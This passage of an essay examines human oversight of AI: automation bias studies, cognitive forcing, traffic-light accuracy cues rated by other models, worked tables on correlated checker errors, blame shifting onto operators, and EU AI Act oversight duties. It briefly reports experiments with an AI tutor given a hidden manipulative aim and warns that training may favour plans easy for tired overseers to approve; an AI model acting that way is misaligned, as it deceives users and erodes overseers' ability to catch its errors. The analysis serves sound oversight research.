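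Studies of individual training point to a similar limit. Practising with failures helps people catch others of the same kind. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians with 20 hours of instruction were still vulnerable to wrong advice. The third premise is therefore true for some familiar failures but doubtful for the unforeseen ones that the argument is about.

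### Changing the task instead of the person

Employers can also redesign the work so that catching an error takes less adaptability. One method is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, the screen may hide the answer until they have entered their own. In an experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A busy hospital might therefore soon switch them off.

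Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People who are forced to produce their own answer may still put little effort into it or lack the knowledge they need.

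Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This finding helps show when to accept one of Green's main arguments, that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. The argument is plausible for a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, since the person judging it can't look at anything that would confirm it. It is much less plausible when a program marks a fracture on an X-ray, because the doctor can look at that spot. Correct suggestions also helped with long texts in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, because readers then knew what to look for.

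The same distinction may explain why researchers disagree about transparency. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a talk to the National Academies, Wickens counts transparency among the great successes of the field. Of 15 studies he and his colleagues reviewed, 12 found that it reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found an increase. Green cites research in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. But Wickens uses the word broadly to include telling people beforehand how the system can fail and showing them the raw data it works from. He also warns designers to keep such displays simple. A pilot who sees the altitudes behind a recommended climb can quickly check the recommendation, but seeing the weights inside a statistical model mostly gives a judge more to read and little help in checking the result.

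Wickens also recommends automating less, for instance by having a system help with diagnosis but leave the decision to the person. This gives up some of the benefit when the system works.

Another approach is to show people how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, tested this approach with 72 physicians, who worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light.

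Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. According to its registration, the trial required at least ten hours of training with language models, so the cues helped people who were already trained. The result is among the more encouraging for physicians who use chatbots, but it doesn't show which of the two cues worked. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily.

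The ratings for particular recommendations came from other AI systems. Three language models from different developers rated each one, and the screen showed the average. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but they may share some, for instance because they all learned from the same outdated medical guideline.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If the three checkers' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and they miss one error in ten, they will approve one wrong answer on average. If they instead share the false belief behind five of the ten errors, they will approve all five and miss one in ten of the rest, for an average of 5.5 wrong answers.

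| | Right answers with a green light | Wrong answers with a green light | Chance that a green-lit answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 85.5 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Half of the AI's errors shared | 85.5 | 5.5 | 6.0% |

Even with shared errors, a green light is better than no information, because without it the chance of an error is 10%. But a doctor who has learned to expect one error in about 87 green lights will get one in about 17, and the light will encourage her to stop checking. The trial could easily have missed this problem because the researchers planted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. To test for shared errors, a hospital would have to use cases that the AI got wrong on its own.

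No trial described here directly compares training with redesign by teaching one group and giving another a better screen. A better screen has the practical advantage of being there at the moment of decision, and it doesn't depend on what someone remembers from a course. Training is more useful when the failure affects the screen too. A doctor who follows a traffic-light cue also needs less adaptability, but the safeguard is then partly another machine that can fail.

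### When the AI is usually right

The fourth premise requires that a person's ability does not decline as the AI improves. Even if it doesn't, a human check can become less valuable. Suppose a doctor rejects 90% of an AI's wrong recommendations and only 2% of its right ones, which is far better than the people in these experiments did. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

| AI's error rate | Errors she catches | Right answers she rejects | Share of her objections that are justified |
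|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 of 1,000 | 180 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 of 100 | 198 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4% |

She improves the results only if the AI is wrong in more than about one in 46 cases, assuming that each question has two possible answers and that her answer replaces the AI's whenever she objects. With the best AI in the table, she corrects nine errors and introduces 200.

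Her defender can reply that an objection needn't settle the matter. If it leads to a second scan or a colleague's opinion, 200 unnecessary checks may be worthwhile for the sake of nine patients. A missed attack or a fatal dose can also do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reply where there is time for a second look, but the hospital then has to plan and pay for that look, which a rule that "a human decides" doesn't provide for.

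People also have fewer errors to correct when the AI is better than they are. Across most of the tasks Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time and the majority answer of several people 50% of the time. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over the AI alone. The best method the researchers found, which used the confidence of both the model and the people, gained 0.4 points, and the study was too small to distinguish that from zero. The model's confidence was little help in finding its mistakes, and in the tasks that involved deceptive AI it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

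However, an AI that is better on average may still be worse at something important. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link or find a researcher's email address. People judged these conversations about as well as GPT-5-mini did (83% right compared with 82%), but they recognised social manipulation that the model missed and missed suspicious links that it recognised. The sample was small and the comparison involved only one small model. Stronger models may leave fewer or different errors for people to catch. Still, the results suggest giving people the kinds of cases they are good at judging, instead of asking them to check everything.

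Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the ability will last. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the attention and skill they need to judge it. They also warn that, because developers often use people's approval to train AI systems, training may favour plans that are easy to approve if tired overseers approve any plan that reads well. That would make the next overseer's job even harder.

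Mitchell and colleagues give two main answers to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. First, a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Second, agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second answer matters most here because a person may learn one version's weaknesses just as the developer replaces it. Another objection is that better explanations and records of what an agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a clearer record can't help someone too tired to read it.

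Their evidence does not fully support their slogan. Much of it comes from self-reports and from studies of general AI use rather than oversight, and direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI is limited. A feedback effect in which tired overseers lead to worse AI is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening. Still, the burden of proof lies with anyone who relies on the fourth premise, and there is no good evidence that the ability lasts through years of nearly flawless AI performance.

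An organisation may be able to maintain an ability that individuals would lose. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Employers could also watch for people who approve as much as before but spend less and less time on it, and make sure nobody oversees work they profit from approving. These measures don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use the data to judge performance rather than to support good oversight.

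### Who takes the blame

An ineffective safeguard can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a riskier system. Suppose a hospital will accept errors in up to 5% of diagnoses. It assumes doctors will catch most of an AI's errors, so it buys one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the doctors catch only 40% of those errors, 6% of diagnoses will still be wrong, an error rate the hospital would have rejected in an AI working alone.

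*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and its makers by taking the blame for something the operator had little control over.

Green gives the example of Detroit police arresting an innocent Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

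Operators don't always end up with the blame. The Paris appeal court blamed the airline and the manufacturer for the crash of flight 447, but not until 17 years later.

Training in adaptability could make this problem worse. If a doctor is certified as able to cope when an AI fails, a hospital may find it easier to blame her when she doesn't, even if nobody could have detected the failure from what she saw. The hospital should have to show that she had the information, time and authority to act before it holds her responsible.

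Green proposes instead that institutions be required to justify the systems they choose before anyone uses them. A government agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and it could go ahead only after public review and approval. This process would be slow, and the agency would have to repeat at least part of the testing whenever the supplier changed the model, because the earlier approval could be out of date.

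### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight in some detail. The EU amended it through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Three articles matter most for people who oversee AI. The Act calls suppliers of AI systems "providers" and organisations that use them "deployers".

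| Article | Main duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Now |
| 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Providers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

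Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as running critical infrastructure, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must still take measures suited to their staff's knowledge and to how they use the AI, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The stated reasons are that strict duties don't suit every organisation and burden small firms. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic. A hospital can therefore comply with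 Article 4 by running a suitable course, even if the course doesn't make anyone better at catching errors.

The amendments didn't change Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 comes close to describing the adaptable person the argument relies on. The system's design must enable overseers to understand what it can and can't do, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. The provider has to make this possible, but nobody has to show that the overseers can do it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

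Article 26 goes further than Article 4 because it requires overseers to have competence as well as training, and requires the deployer to give them the support they need. But it sets no test, pass mark or minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A regulator could reasonably ask a hospital for evidence of competence, but the Act doesn't specify what would count.

These rules don't cover many of the people discussed here. The Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it doesn't protect or bind a Patriot crew. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to AI in aircraft either, although the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The amendments also let the Commission limit Article 14 for some other products if existing safety law protects people at least as well, and the Commission has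 until 2 August 2027 to specify which products.

Technical standards could still make the duties more precise, for example by describing how a provider should test whether people notice when its system fails. The standards are late, and the EU cited the delay as one reason for amending the Act.
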